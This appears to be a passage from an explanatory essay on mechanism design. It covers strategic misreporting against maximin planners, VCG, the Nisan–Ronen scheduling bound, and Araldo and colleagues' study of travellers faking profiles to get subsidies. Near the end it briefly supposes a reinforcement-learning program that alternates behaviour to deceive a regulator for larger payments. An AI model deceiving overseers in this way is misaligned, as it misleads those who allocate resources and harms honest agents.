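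VCG works only when the planner's goal is a sum of the agents' values. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) therefore rules it out for a regulator that wants to reduce emissions. A maximin planner can't rely on VCG either, and an agent can gain by misreporting its values. In the concert game, Bach gives (4, 1) and Stravinsky gives (2, 2), so a maximin planner that receives honest reports chooses Stravinsky. If the first agent instead reports values of 1.5 for Bach and 0 for Stravinsky, the smallest reported value is 1 for Bach and 0 for Stravinsky. The planner then chooses Bach, and the agent gets 4 instead of 2.

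Payments cannot fix this in general. The economist Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that if there are at least three possible outcomes and the agents may value them in any way, a deterministic rule can make honesty optimal only if it chooses the outcome with the highest weighted sum of reported values, possibly after adding a fixed bonus to some outcomes.

### Why everyone can claim to be worst off

Roberts's theorem allows agents to value outcomes in any way. Maximin runs into trouble even when their preferences are very simple. Suppose agent i's welfare is

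b_i + x_i − t_i,

where x_i is a benefit from the planner, t_i is a payment to the planner, and b_i is a private baseline that only the agent knows. One agent has a baseline of 2, another has a baseline of 8, and the planner has 4 to give away. If the planner knew the baselines, it would give everything to the first agent, for a result of (6, 8). If it asks, both agents can say 2. The planner then gives each of them 2, and the smallest welfare is 4 instead of 6.

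No payment rule can separate the two agents, because both want to maximise x_i − t_i. If reporting a baseline of 2 brought a larger net benefit than reporting 8, the agent with 8 would report 2. Honesty can therefore be optimal for both only if the two reports bring the same net benefit, and then the planner can't use them to help the poorer agent. A more elaborate procedure doesn't avoid this because, by the revelation principle, which Garrido-Merchán also sets out, any equilibrium outcome of a procedure can also be achieved by one in which agents report truthfully.

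A maximin planner needs to know the baseline to decide how to divide the 4 units, but a utilitarian planner doesn't, because total welfare is 14 under any division.

Diminishing returns can help reveal who is poorer if the planner can offer to trade money for something else. Suppose welfare is the logarithm of an agent's money minus the unpleasantness of any task it does, and the agents have 2 and 8 units of money. The planner offers 1 unit for a task that lowers either agent's welfare by 0.2. The extra unit adds 0.41 to the poorer agent's welfare and 0.12 to the richer one's, so only the poorer agent accepts, though the task cancels about half of its gain. Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser analysed this kind of self-selection in 1982, and an income tax also separates people by their choices between money and effort.

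The method also assumes that money and the task affect both agents in the same way. A richer agent that minded the task only a fifth as much would accept the offer too, and the planner would mistake it for a poor one. If the planner can offer only money, diminishing returns don't help it tell the agents apart, since both want as much money as they can get. They also don't help with a standard learner, whose return is a plain sum of rewards, so an extra unit of reward counts the same however much the learner already has.

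A planner can also use traits that it can observe and agents can't easily change, such as age, disability or, for a program, the hardware it runs on. The economist George Akerlof called this tagging in 1978. Tags that miss even a few poor agents are a problem for maximin. Suppose ten agents are equally poor and the tag identifies nine of them. Giving more to the tagged agents leaves less for the tenth, so a planner that cares about the smallest actual return would do better to ignore the tag. If it cares about the smallest expected return, and each poor agent has the same 90% chance of getting the tag, using the tag may still be worthwhile.

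Audits have a similar effect to tags. In the example with baselines of 2 and 8, the richer agent gains 2 by lying. If the planner checks one claim in ten and takes back the money from liars, it must also fine them more than 18 to make lying unprofitable. Audits work only if the auditor can measure the baseline. Reading a learner's code would show its reward function, but not whether the developer had chosen a low scale to make the agent look poor.

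### Sharing work among selfish machines

Even when everything the planner needs to know affects the agents' choices and everyone measures it in the same unit, aiming at the worst-off agent can cause large losses. The best-known case is a scheduling problem that the computer scientists Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen introduced in 1999. A planner must divide a set of tasks among n machines. Only a machine's owner knows how long the machine would take on each task, and the owner wants to maximise pay minus working time. The planner wants to minimise the working time of the busiest machine. If each machine's return is minus its working time, this is maximin applied to returns before payments.

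VCG minimises total working time instead. It gives each task to the machine that reports the shortest time for it and pays that machine the second-shortest reported time. Suppose there are ten tasks and ten machines, and one machine needs 0.99 hours for any task while the others need 1 hour. VCG gives all ten tasks to the faster machine, which takes 9.9 hours, although the machines could finish in 1 hour by doing one task each.

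In general, with n machines, VCG's heaviest load is at most n times the lowest possible. No machine works longer than the total time under VCG. Because VCG minimizes total time, this total is no more than the total under the schedule with the lowest heaviest load, which is at most n times that schedule's heaviest load.

Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic mechanism that makes honesty optimal can guarantee a ratio better than n, but they proved only a lower bound of 2. The proof of that bound relies on how such a mechanism must assign tasks. A machine's pay for a given set of tasks can depend only on the other machines' reports, and the machine gets the set with the highest pay minus time. If it becomes faster at the tasks it has and slightly slower at all others, its current set becomes more attractive, so it must keep exactly the same tasks.

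Now suppose two machines each need 1 hour for each of three tasks. One of them must get at least two tasks:

- If the split is two and one, let the machine with one task become almost instant at it and slightly slower at the others. The tasks stay where they are, and the other machine takes 2 hours. Moving one of its tasks would let both finish in about 1 hour.
- If one machine gets all three tasks, let it become almost instant at one and slightly faster at the other two. It still keeps all three and takes about 2 hours, when sharing them would take about 1.

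For two decades, researchers raised the lower bound only to small constants such as 2.41 and 2.62. In 2021, George Christodoulou, Elias Koutsoupias and Annamária Kovács raised it to 1 + √(n − 1), which is 4 for ten machines. In 2023, they proved the full conjecture, so the bound for ten machines is 10. VCG, though crude, is therefore the best possible mechanism by this measure.

The theorem also covers mechanisms with unlimited computing power, so the loss comes entirely from private information and incentives. VCG reaches the optimum for the sum with the same private information, so the theorem is the clearest known measure of what a planner can lose by aiming at the worst-off agent instead of the total.

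The theorem is a worst-case result, though, and it assumes that each machine may be fast at some tasks and slow at others in any pattern. Aaron Archer and Éva Tardos showed in 2001 that a truthful mechanism can minimise the heaviest load if the machines differ only in overall speed. The theorem also doesn't cover mechanisms that randomise. For those, Ahuva Mu'alem and Michael Schapira proved a much weaker lower bound of 2 − 1/n in 2007.

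Nisan and Ronen showed that machines have no incentive to misreport their speed if the planner can measure how long each one actually took before paying it. The planner compensates each machine for its working time and adds a bonus that shrinks as the heaviest load on any machine grows, so each machine gains most when that load is as small as possible.

### Pretending over time

Even if a planner learns from behaviour instead of reports, agents can mislead it by changing how they behave. Araldo and colleagues study how much an agent can gain this way. In their model, a regulator repeatedly offers a traveller a subsidy for choosing the least polluting option, such as cycling. The best subsidy depends on the traveller's profile, and someone who already likes cycling gets less. The regulator estimates the profile from past trips, so a keen cyclist can pretend to be a driver to get a larger subsidy.

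Earlier models of such deception usually assumed that the regulator believes whatever profile the agent reports. The cyclist could then claim to be a driver, keep cycling and collect the larger subsidy. If the regulator looks at actual trips, the cyclist has to drive often enough to look like a driver, including on trips it would rather cycle. Pretending then benefits the cyclist only if the extra subsidy is worth more to it than cycling those trips.

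Araldo and colleagues prove that the gain at step t is at most

R × √((t − 1)D/2).

R is the difference in the agent's expected utility between the highest and lowest subsidy while it is pretending. D measures how much a single choice can reveal about which of the two profiles the agent is following, and it is zero if both profiles choose alike. If C is the smallest cost of pretending per step, lying cannot pay at any step before

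t = 1 + (2/D)(C/R)².

For example, if C is half of R and D is 0.05, then t = 11, so lying brings no net benefit in the first ten steps.

Because the bound falls with D, a regulator that finds profiles harder to tell apart gives agents less reason to fake one, but it also gives the wrong subsidy to a larger number of honest agents. Araldo and colleagues tested the model in simulations based on travel data from London, with three profiles that preferred cycling, public transport and driving. The best subsidy for a cycling trip was £0 for the cycling profile, £0.10 for the public transport profile and £0.90 for the driving profile. A cyclist did better by lying when the regulator believed the reported profile, but did better by being honest when the regulator learned from trips.

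This is encouraging, but the model allows only one kind of deception, in which an agent picks a false profile and imitates it at every step. Araldo and colleagues exclude agents that plan ahead because they want to model people with limited foresight. A program trained by reinforcement learning might instead drive until the regulator classified it as a driver, cycle for the larger subsidy, and drive again only when the regulator began to change its estimate. The bound on the gain also grows with time, so it gives no assurance over long periods.

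Their regulator also has a different goal from a maximin planner's. It minimises pollution and its own spending, and pays more to travellers who need more persuading. Araldo and colleagues describe this as a form of equity, but the traveller who is hardest to persuade may be rich and have a comfortable car.

The protection they find also depends on the agent having to behave differently to match a false profile. An agent with a baseline of 8 makes exactly the same choices as one with a baseline of 2, so it loses nothing by claiming to be poorer, and nobody can detect the lie from its choices.
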